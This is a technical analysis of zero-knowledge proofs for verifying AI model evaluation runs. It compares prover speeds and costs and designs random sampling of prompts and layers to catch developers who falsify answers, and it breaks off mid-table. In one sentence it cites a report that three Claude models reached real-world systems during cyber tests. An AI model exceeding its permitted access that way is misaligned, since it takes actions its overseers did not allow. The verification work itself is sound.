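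The model uses 17 billion active parameters per token, but far more across a whole text. In each mixture-of-experts layer, each token in a 1,024-token text goes to one of 128 experts. That is an average of eight tokens per expert, so most experts probably process at least one. The prover has to load and fold an expert's weights even if that expert processes only one token, so this part of the work depends more on total parameters than on active ones.

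The weights take up about 232 GB, nearly three times the memory of the H100 that Anthropic used. FlashProve keeps them in main memory and copies them to the GPU in segments, so it can run on a machine with one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of main memory (260 GB in some accounts). The main memory needed grows with the total number of parameters, so a 2-trillion-parameter model stored in the same format would need nearly 1.2 terabytes for its weights alone.

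### Why batching makes it six times faster

FlashProve accepts up to 64 requests in a batch. The table combines 孙's timings for batches of 1 and 24 requests with the speed Razzaq quotes for batches of 64, which are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch | Time per request | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 s | 58 s | 17.6 |
| 24 | 223 s | 9.3 s | 110 |
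| 64 | 531 s (calculated from the speed) | 8.3 s | 123 |

The first two rows fit the formula

time ≈ 51 s + 7.2 s × (number of requests).

For 64 requests, the formula predicts about 510 seconds, within 4% of the measured result. About 51 seconds of each batch therefore seems to be fixed work. Much of it is probably loading and folding weights, which is very inefficient when each expert has only eight tokens, compared with an average of 192 in a batch of 24.

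Work that does not depend on batch size takes 88% of the time for a single request but only 23% for a batch of 24. Even with unlimited memory, larger batches could not raise the speed much above 140 tokens per second. A developer with thousands of test prompts can fill every batch, so the single-request speed hardly matters for an evaluation run.

### What the speed and overhead figures count

Anthropic ran these tests on one H100 and 24 CPU cores. The team converted a third party's published 4-bit version of Maverick to integer arithmetic. They aimed for 128-bit security, meaning that an attacker should need about 2¹²⁸ steps to cheat. Each request filled a 1,024-token window, and its proof was 18.78 MB.

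The speed of 110 tokens per second counts all 1,024 tokens in the window, although each proof in the main test certified only one.

孙 reports that the team also tried checking every token of the reply, which made no measurable difference to the proving time. Counting only the checked reply tokens, the speed was 39.1 tokens per second, which implies that about 363 of the 1,024 tokens in each window belonged to the reply and the other 661 to the prompt. The prover does the same work in both tests, and the speed is lower only because of leaving the prompt tokens out of the count.

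A developer would therefore choose this option for an evaluation run, provided that the inspector accepts its looser decoding criterion.

Sun's account of the technical report confirms that the 72- to 94-fold overhead is for proving relative to prefill alone, which the team timed on vLLM, a standard serving program. Given FlashProve's speed, the two ratios imply that vLLM processed about 7,900 to 10,300 prompt tokens per second on each GPU.

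Including generation would lower the overhead, but the comparison lacks the generation timings needed to calculate by how much. The arithmetic also differed between the two programs, because the baseline used 8-bit floating-point numbers and the proof covered an integer model made from 4-bit weights.

### FlashProve's limits

The most serious limit for evaluations is the context length of 1,024 tokens, which covers both the prompt and the reply. That is enough for many multiple-choice questions and short refusal tests, but too little for long chains of reasoning or almost any agent task.

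Anthropic suggests that, before a software release, a developer could prove that a model had spent at least a million tokens looking for a vulnerability in a patch and had found none. At 39.1 reply tokens per second, the proof would take about seven hours on one H100, which is affordable. But the search would have to be split into thousands of separate attempts, each leaving the model only a few hundred tokens for reasoning after it had read the code. Failure to find a vulnerability under those conditions would be weak evidence of what the model could do with a longer context.

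It is unclear whether FlashProve can prove sampled replies. Song and Solberg give conflicting accounts, and Anthropic's main test used greedy decoding. The proof covers an integer version of the model, whose answers sometimes differ from the original's. It also assumes that the verifier knows the architecture, including the number and size of the layers and experts. A company that treats those details as trade secrets would have to disclose them to the inspector.

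Another limit is that FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so a user could act on a forged reply before a failed check exposed it. This matters less for evaluations than for ordinary use, because an inspector can wait until all the proofs have arrived before accepting the score.

The code is an unmaintained research prototype. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the work as "intermediate progress". Anthropic formally verified a checker for the proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the prover has no such tooling. A bug in the prover could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights. The developer therefore has more reason than the inspector to audit the prover before using it on a secret model.

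### VerInf on the same model

VerInf, an open-source system, had already produced a proof for Llama 4 Maverick. According to Constantin, Anthropic's post describes this as the only earlier proof for that model. In the published results 孙 gives for a 1,000-token text, proving took about 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop AI computer, and produced a 93.6 GB proof. Checking the proof took another 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores.

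VerInf takes 51 seconds per token, about 900 times as long as FlashProve takes for a single request and about 5,700 times as long as FlashProve takes in a batch of 24. Hardware accounts for some of the difference. A DGX Spark has 128 GB of memory, and Maverick's weights would take 200 GB even at four bits each, so VerInf could not have kept the whole model in memory. The two tests also set up the proving task differently, as 孙 points out.

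VerInf's proof is about 5,000 times the size of FlashProve's, a difference that slower hardware does not explain. The inspector needs longer to check the proof than the developer needs to make it, so a faster prover would not help the inspector. Proving 5,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would take one DGX Spark about eight years and produce 468 terabytes of proofs. VerInf showed that proofs for a model of this size are possible, but they are too large and slow to use in an evaluation.

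### Attestable on Gemma 4 31B

Attestable announced its prover in August 2026, along with $20 million in funding. In its launch post, the company claimed to have solved a problem that was "considered impossible". Its more cautious technical post called the measurements alpha results.

The test model was Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters for every token. According to noze, the prover reached 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a single text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 tokens per second for four texts of 4,000 tokens each. The proofs were between 4.6 and 8.3 MB, and checking them took 0.16 to 0.65 seconds on a CPU. The prover handles contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, about 16 times FlashProve's limit but a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B supports.

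Attestable did not publish total proving times. If its speeds count every token in the text, as FlashProve's do, proving the single long text took about 310 seconds and proving the four shorter ones took about 210. Sable took 398 and 253 seconds for the same text lengths on Qwen2.5-32B, a model of nearly the same size. Attestable's speeds are therefore 20% to 30% higher than those of Sable, an independent system with a documented design, which makes them believable. Both provers are also about a third slower on one long text than on four shorter ones with the same total number of tokens.

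Attestable's small proofs are harder to assess. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token text is 141 MB, at least 17 times the size of Attestable's. Protocol designers can shrink hash-based proofs by making fewer random checks, which weakens soundness, or by having the prover do more work. noze found that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or published the number of checks, a soundness analysis, the prover's memory use or anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Attestable claims 100 bits of security, but an inspector cannot confirm this and should not rely on the proofs until the company publishes the protocol.

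### What ZK-DeepSeek has proved

Wang presents ZK-DeepSeek as a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which would make it the largest model for which anyone had made a proof. However, Wang timed only selected components, including token embedding, normalisation, one of the attention matrices, softmax and the sigmoid function. There is no measured time for a complete layer or a complete reply.

Proving a single component can take hours. The conversion of tokens into lists took 4,823 seconds to prove. The rotation of the queries, a simple operation that marks each token's position in the text, took 19,275 seconds, or more than five hours.

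The time appears to depend almost entirely on how many separate proofs the machine has to make and merge, one for each small piece of a component. The softmax test used a matrix with 24 rows, which suggests a text of 24 tokens. At that length, the conversion step has 768 pieces and the rotation has 3,072, so both took about 6.3 seconds per piece even though they perform different arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3 rotates queries in each of its 61 layers. If every layer took as long as the one tested, proving these rotations alone would take nearly 14 days for 24 tokens. Wang ran the test on a desktop workstation with 64 GB of main memory, but the pieces are independent, so many machines could share the work. Larger pieces would also help, since Wang found the normalisation step significantly more efficient with pieces of 112 numbers than with pieces of 48.

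In ZK-DeepSeek, Wang preserves most of the model's precision by storing the weights as 32- and 64-bit integers, which expands the model from 680 GB to 2.5 TB. FlashProve starts from 4-bit weights and produces a 232 GB model, less than a tenth of that size, with 60% as many parameters. To run the 2.5 TB model on a single consumer GPU, Wang loads each layer and each selected expert from disk when needed.

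### Cost per active parameter

The table compares the complete proofs by time per token per billion active parameters. Times for Attestable assume that its speeds are based on every token in the text.

| System and model | Hardware | Texts | Time per token | Time per token and billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 96 GB GPU | 4 of 4,096 tokens | 15.4 ms | 0.48 ms |
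| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 96 GB GPU | 1 of 16,384 | 24.3 ms | 0.75 ms |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 4 of about 4,000 | 13.0 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 1 of about 16,000 | 18.9 ms | 0.61 ms |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 24 of 1,024 | 9.1 ms | 0.53 ms |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 1 of 1,024 | 57 ms | 3.3 ms |
| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | DGX Spark | 1 of 1,000 | 51 s | 3,000 ms |

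Sable, Attestable's prover and FlashProve all take about half a millisecond per token per billion active parameters when a batch contains several texts. Timings for zkLLM on smaller models and an older GPU conflict, ranging from about 3 to 30 milliseconds by the same measure.

The three newer provers agree partly by coincidence. FlashProve's short texts reduce its proving time because they need little attention work, while its many lightly used experts increase it. Sable also saves time by not hiding the weights. Half a millisecond is still a reasonable first estimate for a large batch of short transcripts on a data-centre GPU. It is far too low for single requests to a mixture-of-experts model, where FlashProve's figure is 3.3 milliseconds, and no measurements support it for mixture-of-experts models at contexts much longer than 1,024 tokens.

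## Budgeting a full proof of an evaluation run

A developer can turn FlashProve's speed into a budget for a whole evaluation run. On one H100, in batches of 24 requests, it processes about 110 tokens per second of a model with 17 billion active parameters. If the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the number of active parameters, then

GPU-hours = prompts × tokens per prompt × (active parameters / 17 billion) / (110 × 3,600).

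"Tokens per prompt" means the length of the whole transcript, including the reply. For a model like Llama 4 Maverick, one GPU-hour covers 396,000 tokens.

The 5,000-prompt test with transcripts of 1,024 tokens has 5.12 million tokens, so its proof takes 12.9 GPU-hours. As a check, the run fills 209 batches, which take 12.8 to 13.1 hours at the 221 to 226 seconds per batch that Razzaq gives. Committing to the weights adds a one-time 39 minutes. At FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, prefill alone for the same transcripts would take about 11 GPU-minutes.

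### What the formula assumes

The formula is only as good as these assumptions:

- Proving time is proportional to active parameters.
- Speed does not depend on the length of the text.
- The developer fills every batch. With one request at a time, the same run would take about 82 hours.
- Transcripts fill the 1,024-token window. If the software pads shorter ones, a 300-token transcript takes as long to prove as a full one.
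- The developer proves each transcript once, and the inspector grades the replies outside the proof.

The other two provers for models above 30 billion parameters allow a rough test of the first two assumptions. For Qwen2.5-32B, the formula predicts 58 tokens per second. Solberg's prover, Sable, reached 65 on four texts of 4,096 tokens and 41 on one text of 16,384. For Gemma 4 31B, the formula predicts 60. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable reported 77 on four texts of about 4,000 tokens and 53 on one text of about 16,000.

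All four results are within 30% of the prediction. In both comparisons, though, the formula predicts worse performance than was measured for the shorter texts and better performance for the long one, so the assumption of constant speed already fails at 16,000 tokens.

### Three cases

The table applies the formula to a short question-and-answer test, a test with long reasoning, and a large set of agent tasks. The last column is for a model with 100 billion active parameters, which needs 5.9 times as much work per token.

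| Evaluation run | Total tokens | 17 billion active | 100 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 transcripts of 1,024 tokens | 5.12 million | 13 GPU-hours, $39 | 76 GPU-hours, $230 |
| 5,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens | 100 million | 253 GPU-hours, $760 | 1,485 GPU-hours, $4,500 |
| Agent tasks of any length | 1 billion | 2,525 GPU-hours, $7,600 | 14,850 GPU-hours, $45,000 |

The prices assume $3 per GPU-hour, a round number for illustration and not a quoted market rate, and they scale in proportion to it. As a check, three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026) values about 1,700 H100s at tens of millions of dollars. Spread over three years of constant use, that is somewhere between $0.45 and $2.25 per GPU-hour for the hardware, before electricity, the host machine and the rental company's margin.

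Transcripts are independent, so the developer can shorten the wait by using more GPUs. A hundred H100s would finish the 2,525-hour job in about 25 hours if each has access to enough main memory.

Existing zero-knowledge software can prove only the first case, and only for the 17-billion-parameter column, where FlashProve has run on the actual model. The other five entries are extrapolations. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens. Sable and Attestable's prover stop at around 16,000, still short of the second case, and Sable's proofs would leak a secret model's weights.

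The developer also cannot split a 20,000-token transcript into twenty windows of up to 1,024 tokens and prove each one separately with FlashProve, because the tokens in the last window depend on all the earlier text through attention. A proof covering only the last 1,024 tokens would be for a different computation, in which the model runs without the earlier text and produces different outputs. To link the windows, the software would have to commit to the keys and values from each window and prove that later windows used them.

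### What long contexts add

The published timings also show how fast the time per token rises with text length. Sable's rises by 0.72 microseconds for every extra token of length. Attestable's two speeds imply 0.49 microseconds, if they count every token in the text. A correction for the formula is therefore

extra GPU-hours = total tokens × (transcript length − 1,024) × (0.49 to 0.72 μs) / 3,600 s.

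The correction subtracts 1,024 because FlashProve's measured speed already includes attention over a text of that length. Its size depends on how many layers the model has and how many separate sets of queries each layer compares. It does not depend directly on the number of active parameters, since attention between pairs of tokens uses no weights.

The next table adds the correction to the earlier estimates, assuming the model does about as much attention work as the two models of roughly 30 billion parameters that the constants come from.

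| Evaluation run | 17 billion active | 100 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens | 510–630 GPU-hours | 1,740–1,870 GPU-hours |
| 1 billion tokens in transcripts of 20,000 | 5,100–6,300 | 17,400–18,600 |
| 1 billion tokens in transcripts of 100,000 | 16,000–22,300 | 28,300–34,600 |
| 1 billion tokens in transcripts of 1 million | 138,000–202,000 | 151,000–215,000 |

For the reasoning test, the simple formula is too low by a factor of 2 to 2.5 for the smaller model and by about a quarter or less for the larger one. For agent tasks, it can be much too low. The same billion tokens take about 30 times as long to prove in million-token transcripts as in 20,000-token ones, and the number of active parameters hardly matters when transcripts are a million tokens long. At $3 per GPU-hour, the proof for the smaller model costs $7,600 according to the simple formula, but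 actually costs between $48,000 and $67,000 for 100,000-token transcripts and at least $410,000 for million-token ones.

The lower rows are the least certain. No one has published a measurement above about 16,000 tokens for a model of this size, so the last row extends a trend to texts 60 times as long. A model with 100 billion active parameters would also probably have more layers and more sets of queries than the two test models, which would raise the figures in the right-hand column.

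Long texts also create a memory problem. Sable's witness for 16,384 tokens takes up 2.4 terabytes, and roughly half of that comes from attention between pairs of tokens. The attention part grows with the square of the text's length, so for a million tokens it would take up about 4.5 petabytes, or some 70 terabytes for each of the model's 64 layers. Because Sable's prover holds one layer's witness on the GPU at a time, it would have to split each layer's attention into many hundreds of pieces and prove that they fit together.

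Ordinary inference used to have a similar problem. According to three.dev, a model reading a million tokens in 2022 would have needed more than 130 terabytes of GPU memory beyond its weights, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, needs 890 megabytes. The first big reduction came from FlashAttention, which avoids storing the full table of attention scores. A prover can recompute the scores instead of storing them, but its proof still has to cover every one, so it cannot save memory in the same way.

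Several of the later savings do not help a prover much either. Storing keys and values at lower precision, or sharing them between sets of queries, reduces the memory a model needs but leaves the number of comparisons unchanged. The compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4 could help more. If a model merges every four earlier tokens into one entry, for example, the prover has a quarter as many comparisons to prove. It would also have to prove that the merging was done correctly and, if the model reads only some of the entries, that the model picked the right ones. The figures in the million-token row could therefore be far too high for such a model, but no published prover timing shows by how much.

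### How large real evaluations are

The first case is close to the size of real short tests such as GSM8K, a school maths test with 1,319 questions. If each question and its answer together fit in 1,024 tokens, a full proof for a model like Maverick takes 3.4 GPU-hours. Reasoning models often write much more than that for one problem, and the test then belongs with the second case. Repeating each prompt gives a better estimate of rare behaviour but multiplies the GPU-hours by the number of repeats.

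Agent tests vary much more. In Anthropic's example of a vulnerability search, described by 孙, the model spends at least a million tokens on attempts at one software patch. At a million tokens each, a billion tokens would cover a thousand patches. The proof would take 2,500 GPU-hours if the model makes many short attempts at each patch, and 200,000 if it makes one very long attempt.

Some developers' test archives are larger still. ainauten's *Anthropic says three Claude models reached real-world systems during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic went back through more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs. A "run" there probably means one attempt at one task, and the report does not give the number of tokens. The budget can only be a range:

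- At 20,000 tokens per attempt, the archive would hold 2.8 billion tokens, and a full proof for a model like Maverick would take 14,000 to 18,000 GPU-hours.
- At 100,000 tokens per attempt, it would hold 14 billion tokens, and a full proof would take 226,000 to 315,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly 310 to 440 H100s for a month, or $0.7 million to $0.9 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

These attempts involved more than one model, and the developer would need a separate commitment for each. Even so, a leading developer could afford the computing in the higher estimate. The lack of software that can prove a 100,000-token transcript is a bigger obstacle than the price.

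A developer should also check what its token counts include. A test harness (the program that runs the agent and its tools) may report only the tokens the model wrote, but the formula uses the token count for the whole transcript, including the tools' output.

### Undisclosed model sizes

Outsiders cannot put a frontier model's true size into the formula if its developer keeps it secret, but this makes little practical difference for short tests. A model with a trillion active parameters, 59 times as many as Maverick, would need about 760 GPU-hours for the first case, which would cost $2,300 and take less than eight hours on a hundred H100s. A company that can train a model of any plausible size could also afford to prove a 5,000-prompt test with short answers, as long as proving time grows no faster than the parameter count.

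The inspector can estimate the prover's workload from the architecture details that FlashProve's verifier needs, and can use that estimate to judge a developer's complaint that a proof would take too long.

Total parameters affect the time too, because the prover has to load and fold the weights of lightly used experts. FlashProve's timings split into about 51 seconds of fixed work per batch and 172 seconds for the 24 requests. If the fixed work grows with total parameters and the rest with active parameters, then

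time per batch of 24 ≈ 51 s × (total / 400 billion) + 172 s × (active / 17 billion).

| Model | Time per batch, simple formula | Time per batch, with total parameters | First case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion total, 100 billion active | 1,310 s | 1,390 s | 81 GPU-hours |
| 2 trillion total, 20 billion active | 260 s | 460 s | 27 GPU-hours |

The simple formula works well for the first model, whose ratio of total to active parameters is close to Maverick's. For the second model, which uses only 1% of its parameters for each token, the formula leaves out over 40% of the work. Larger batches would reduce this error, but GPU memory limits batch size.

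Committing to the weights would also take longer, nearly five hours for a model with 3 trillion parameters at FlashProve's rate. A developer that tests many versions of a model during training would have to repeat this for each version.

The main memory needed grows with total parameters. FlashProve's format uses about 0.58 bytes per parameter, and Pogorelec puts Maverick's total requirement at about 290 GB, which leaves about 58 GB for everything except the weights. The table scales up the weights but keeps the 58 GB fixed, so its figures are low estimates. The last column uses Sable's format, which stores each weight in 8 bits and takes about 1.09 bytes per parameter.

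| Total parameters | Main memory, FlashProve's format | Weights alone, Sable's format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.64 TB | 1.1 TB |
| 3 trillion | 1.8 TB | 3.3 TB |
| 5 trillion | 3.0 TB | 5.4 TB |

Eight provers, each on its own GPU in one server, could in principle all read a single copy of the weights. On separate machines, each would need its own copy, and the price per GPU-hour would have to include that memory. Loading layers and experts from disk, as Wang does, would remove most of the memory requirement but make each batch slower. A developer that does not normally serve its model at 4 bits would have to run the evaluation on a 4-bit version or pay for more memory.

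### How far the cost has fallen

The table shows how long several provers would take to prove 5,000 short transcripts on a single machine. Each figure is the published time for one text multiplied by 5,000, except where the test covered a longer text or a batch.

| Prover and model | Measured by | Hardware | GPU-hours for 5,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf, Llama 4 Maverick | VerInf's developers | DGX Spark | 71,500 |
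| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | Sun and colleagues | A100 | 560 |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | Anchuri and colleagues | RTX 3090 | 540 |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | Xia and colleagues | A100 | 47 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | Anthropic | H100 | 13 |

The third row is based on the 388.3 seconds that Anchuri and colleagues measured for one proof. FlashProve would need 5.3 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion active parameters, if its proving time is proportional to active parameters. That is about a hundredth of the GPU time in the third row. If we instead use the time that Xia and colleagues measured for the same program, the reduction is only about ninefold, and part of it comes from the newer GPU.

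The range in compute per parameter is too wide to support a trend line, and it doesn't account for model size. zkLLM's largest published test used a model with 13 billion parameters, and FlashProve has produced a proof for one with 400 billion.

### Earlier judgements that such proofs were infeasible

In early 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described full proofs as thousands of times slower than inference and infeasible for large models. It proposed methods with weaker guarantees, one of which was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass through Llama-2-7B. Full proofs may have sped up by more than a factor of 15 since then, depending on which zkLLM timing is right.

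Anchuri and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that full proofs of machine-learning models "still appear to be infeasible". They gave three reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

A 2022 reference estimates that proofs typically take at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself. General-purpose circuits have this overhead because the prover performs expensive cryptographic operations for every elementary step, but sumcheck-based provers avoid this for matrix products. FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times relative to prefill, so the general figure no longer applies to language models.

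Their second reason was that zkLLM took around 15 minutes to prove the output of a 13-billion-parameter model. FlashProve now takes 58 seconds to prove a single request to a much larger model, or about 9 seconds per request in a batch.

The third reason was that a proof must add almost no overhead, because companies run inference constantly and users expect quick replies. This still rules out full proofs for most commercial use, since a company would need dozens more GPUs to prove everything that one busy GPU serves. The same objection applies to one use that Anthropic has in mind. Some policy proposals would require companies to use certain hardware for inference instead of for training stronger models, and Sun explains that regulators could ask for proofs of the inference done over some period. Those proofs would have to cover nearly everything the hardware did, which would take dozens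 of times the original computation, and they would not show that the company wasn't training on other hardware.

An evaluation run is much easier to prove because it is small and no one is waiting for a reply. Anchuri and colleagues say training can also tolerate slower proofs because developers do it infrequently. If an evaluation uses one ten-thousandth of a developer's inference compute, proving it with a 94-fold overhead would add only about 1% to the total. A proof costing $39, or even $2,300, is unlikely to deter anyone when the test decides whether a company may release a model, though 孙 quotes an online commenter who asked who would pay such a high price for FlashProve's proofs.

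People who work on verification have also become more optimistic. *AViD Workshop 2026* summarises a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois and calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. An evaluation does not require proofs that fast. An inspector who can wait a week for the result can accept a delay of about four minutes per batch, but still needs a prover that handles long transcripts and keeps the weights secret.

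Full proofs of agent evaluations still face a strong objection, but the reason for it has changed. They were first ruled out because, by early estimates, even a short reply took too long to prove. Short replies are now practical to prove, but agent transcripts are long, and attention work grows with the square of their length. The only published prover that hides the weights of a frontier-sized model also stops at 1,024 tokens.

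## Proving only a random sample of prompts or layers

A developer can avoid most of the computation of a full proof by proving only some of the transcripts, as long as it cannot predict which ones. It still runs the model on every prompt, and the score still comes from all the replies. The sample serves only to catch replies that the committed model did not produce. Sampling reduces the number of checks, unlike the method of Anchuri and colleagues, which reduces the work each check requires.

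If the inspector may read the replies, the steps for the 5,000-prompt run are:

1. The developer commits to the weights. It then receives the prompts and the inspector's number n, which fixes the random seeds for the replies.
2. The developer runs the model and sends the inspector all 5,000 transcripts. It also publishes a hash of the file, so that others can confirm later that the file did not change.
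3. The inspector draws 60 prompts at random.
4. The developer proves those 60 transcripts.
5. The inspector checks that each proof matches the transcript in the file, then scores the whole file.

### Why the draw comes last

A developer that knew the sample before step 2 could run the model honestly on those 60 prompts and write the other 4,940 replies by hand, and every proof would still be valid.

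The developer must not be able to compute the random sample itself. If the sample were derived from a hash of the answer file, the developer could change a word in one false answer, hash the file again, and repeat until the sample missed every false answer. With 5% of the answers falsified and a sample of 60 prompts, this would take about 22 attempts on average. Deriving random questions from a hash is safe in Sable because a false claim passes only about once in 10³¹ attempts.

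*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a design that proves randomly chosen blocks of a model's computation. If the prover draws the sample itself, it can search for a favourable one. Song reports that this search takes 12.5 milliseconds on the prover's own machine, so the design needs an outside source of randomness.

A larger sample can compensate for private retries, but it must be much larger. If the developer can make 2⁶⁴ attempts and the inspector wants to keep the developer's overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, catching 5% falsification takes about 1,200 proofs instead of 60.

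The effect is smaller in Song's own design, which samples parts of the computation behind one reply. It needs 315 draws if the provider derives them and 153 if an outsider supplies the seed after the provider has committed. Part of that reduction comes from accepting a higher chance of error, about one in a million instead of one in a trillion. Song's table implies 213 draws with an outside seed at the stricter level.

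The simplest method is for the inspector to choose the random sample. Other parties might suspect the inspector of telling the developer the sample in advance. Using a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, would remove that suspicion. The agreement would have to specify, before the run, which future beacon output to use. The inspector would also have to record the file's hash before that output appeared and check the proofs against both, as Song requires of auditors. The developer must not get a new sample because it dislikes the first.

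### The chance of catching false answers

Suppose a fraction f of the answers is false. One random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

With f = 5% and k = 60, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. With f = 1%, a 95% chance requires 299 proofs.

The formula allows the inspector to draw the same prompt twice. *Seal, Then Sample* gives the exact chance of a miss without repeats as C(M − b, s) / C(M, s), where M is the number of items, b is the number of false items, s is the number of draws, and C(a, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from a. The difference is small unless the sample is a large part of the run. For 1% falsification, excluding repeats lowers the requirement from 299 proofs to 290.

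The table uses the exact formula and FlashProve's 223 seconds for a batch of 24 short transcripts.

| False answers out of 5,000 | Chance that 60 proofs catch one | Proofs for a 95% chance | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (10%) | 99.8% | 29 | 7 minutes |
| 250 (5%) | 95% | 59 | 11 minutes |
| 50 (1%) | 45% | 290 | 48 minutes |
| 10 (0.2%) | 11% | 1,294 | 3.3 hours |
| 1 (0.02%) | 1.2% | 4,750 | 12.3 hours |

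Sixty prompts fit in three batches, which take about 11 minutes to prove. Three batches can hold 72 prompts, so the developer could prove 12 more in the same time and raise the chance of catching 5% falsification to 97.5%. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, longer than making the proofs. The inspector receives about 1.1 GB of proofs instead of 94 GB.

Sampling also lowers the overhead. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as prefill, but proving only 60 of the 5,000 transcripts, or 1.2% of the run, takes about as much GPU time as prefill for all 5,000. Song suggests sampling for commercial services for the same reason. Proving one reply in Song's tests took about 103 times as long as generating it, so a provider that proved 1% of its replies would roughly double its computing.

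The number of proofs needed does not depend on the size of the run, so sampling saves the most computation on the largest runs. For the archive of 141,000 cybersecurity attempts, proving 299 randomly chosen attempts would give a 95% chance of catching falsification if 1% of the attempts were falsified. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, these proofs would take roughly 480 to 670 GPU-hours, compared with at least 226,000 for the whole archive, if a prover could handle transcripts that long.

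The 95% is the chance of catching a developer that falsified a given share of its answers. The probability that a developer with 60 valid proofs was honest also depends on how likely it was to cheat in the first place.

Repeated evaluations give the inspector more chances to catch falsified answers. A developer that falsifies 1% of its answers in every run has a 45% chance of getting caught in each run, and a 95% chance of getting caught at least once in five runs. The five-run figure holds only if the inspector draws a new sample for each run. *Seal, Then Sample* cautions that a request that nobody audits again gets only one draw.

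### How much falsification would change the finding

The inspector can choose f by calculating how many answers the developer would have to falsify to turn a fail into a pass. Suppose a model must refuse at least 4,500 of 5,000 dangerous requests, and the developer reports 4,800 refusals. If the true number is below 4,500, at least 301 of the reported refusals are false. That is 6% of all the answers, and checking proofs for 60 randomly chosen answers would catch at least one false refusal with a probability of nearly 98%.

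If the developer reports only 4,520 refusals, 21 false ones would be enough to hide a fail. Sixty proofs would have a 22% chance of catching at least one of them, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 660 proofs. Because a narrow pass needs more proofs than a comfortable one, the inspector should set the sample size after seeing the reported score.

The inspector can sample only the answers that count toward the developer's score, because falsifying the others cannot create a false pass. This saves the most proofs when few answers support the finding. Suppose a developer claims that its model can solve at least 250 of 5,000 hard problems and reports 300 solutions. The claim is false only if at least 51 of the 300 are false, and proving a random 16 of them would then catch at least one false solution with 95% probability. Sampling from all 5,000 answers would take 284 proofs to reach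 the same probability.

On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is favourable, so the developer has an incentive to report successes as failures. If the limit is 250 successes and the developer reports 100, it would have to hide at least 151 among the 4,900 reported failures to conceal that the model exceeded the limit. The inspector would sample from those failures and need 95 proofs. A claim that two versions of a model score about the same could be false in either direction, so checking it requires samples of both reported successes and reported failures.

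### When one answer decides the finding

Sampling works poorly when a single reply can decide the result. An agreement might bar the release of any model that produces working instructions for a certain weapon, even once in 5,000 attempts. A developer that got one such reply would need to falsify only that reply, and a random sample of 60 proofs would miss it 98.8% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it requires 4,750 proofs, so the developer might as well prove the whole run, which takes about 13 GPU-hours for short prompts.

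A developer might want to show a regulator that its model has a dangerous ability that calls for stricter security. This takes only one proof, but it has to cover the transcript in which the model succeeded. Proofs of 60 other transcripts would be no evidence of the ability, however the inspector chose them.

An inspector can supplement the random sample by reading the file and adding the replies that matter most or look suspicious. These hand-picked replies cannot replace any of the random draws, because the detection formula applies only to random draws.

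*AZR* (Virani, 2026) describes a related scheme for AI services on blockchains. It scores each query by the money at stake, its exposure to attack and the sensitivity of its data, then chooses among trusted hardware, a challenge period and a zero-knowledge proof. An inspector could similarly require proofs for every prompt in the most dangerous category and sample the rest. The paper warns that an attacker could manipulate the risk score, so the inspector should assign the categories without the developer's help.

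### Proving only some layers

Developers can also save work by proving only part of the computation behind each answer. *NanoZK* makes this easy because it proves each layer separately, but full soundness requires checking every layer's proof, since a valid proof for one layer does not show that the layer's input was correct.

One false layer is enough to forge a reply. The developer can run the model honestly up to the last layer, replace that layer's output with numbers that lead to the words it wants, and compute everything else correctly. *Seal, Then Sample* explains that stronger proofs of the other layers do not help, because nothing in the design spreads the error to those layers, where a sample might find it.

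In its test on Llama-2-70B, that system divided the computation into 163 blocks. It proved two blocks that it always checks and three drawn at random from the other 161. According to Song, proving these five took 1,259 seconds. If one of the 161 blocks was false, the chance of selecting it was 3 in 161, or 1.9%. Proving all 163 would take over 11 hours if the time grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

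Sampling layers works much better against a provider that wants to save money than against a developer that wants to fake an evaluation. In Song's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, substituting a smaller model or a 4-bit version made every unit of computation count as false under the paper's accounting rule, so even a few random checks would expose the substitution. A developer faking an evaluation can run the real model and change only what it needs to.

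Prompts and layers differ in how much a cheat has to falsify. A score is a sum over prompts, so changing it by 300 points takes 300 false answers. A reply is computed through a sequence of layers, each using the previous one's output, so falsifying a single layer can change the reply completely.

Proving only some layers can still be useful if they are chosen at random, separately for each prompt. The table compares four ways of using the work of 60 full proofs to check a developer that falsifies 5% of its answers, always in the same layer. It assumes that proving a tenth of the layers takes a tenth of the work.

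| What the developer proves | Chance of catching it |
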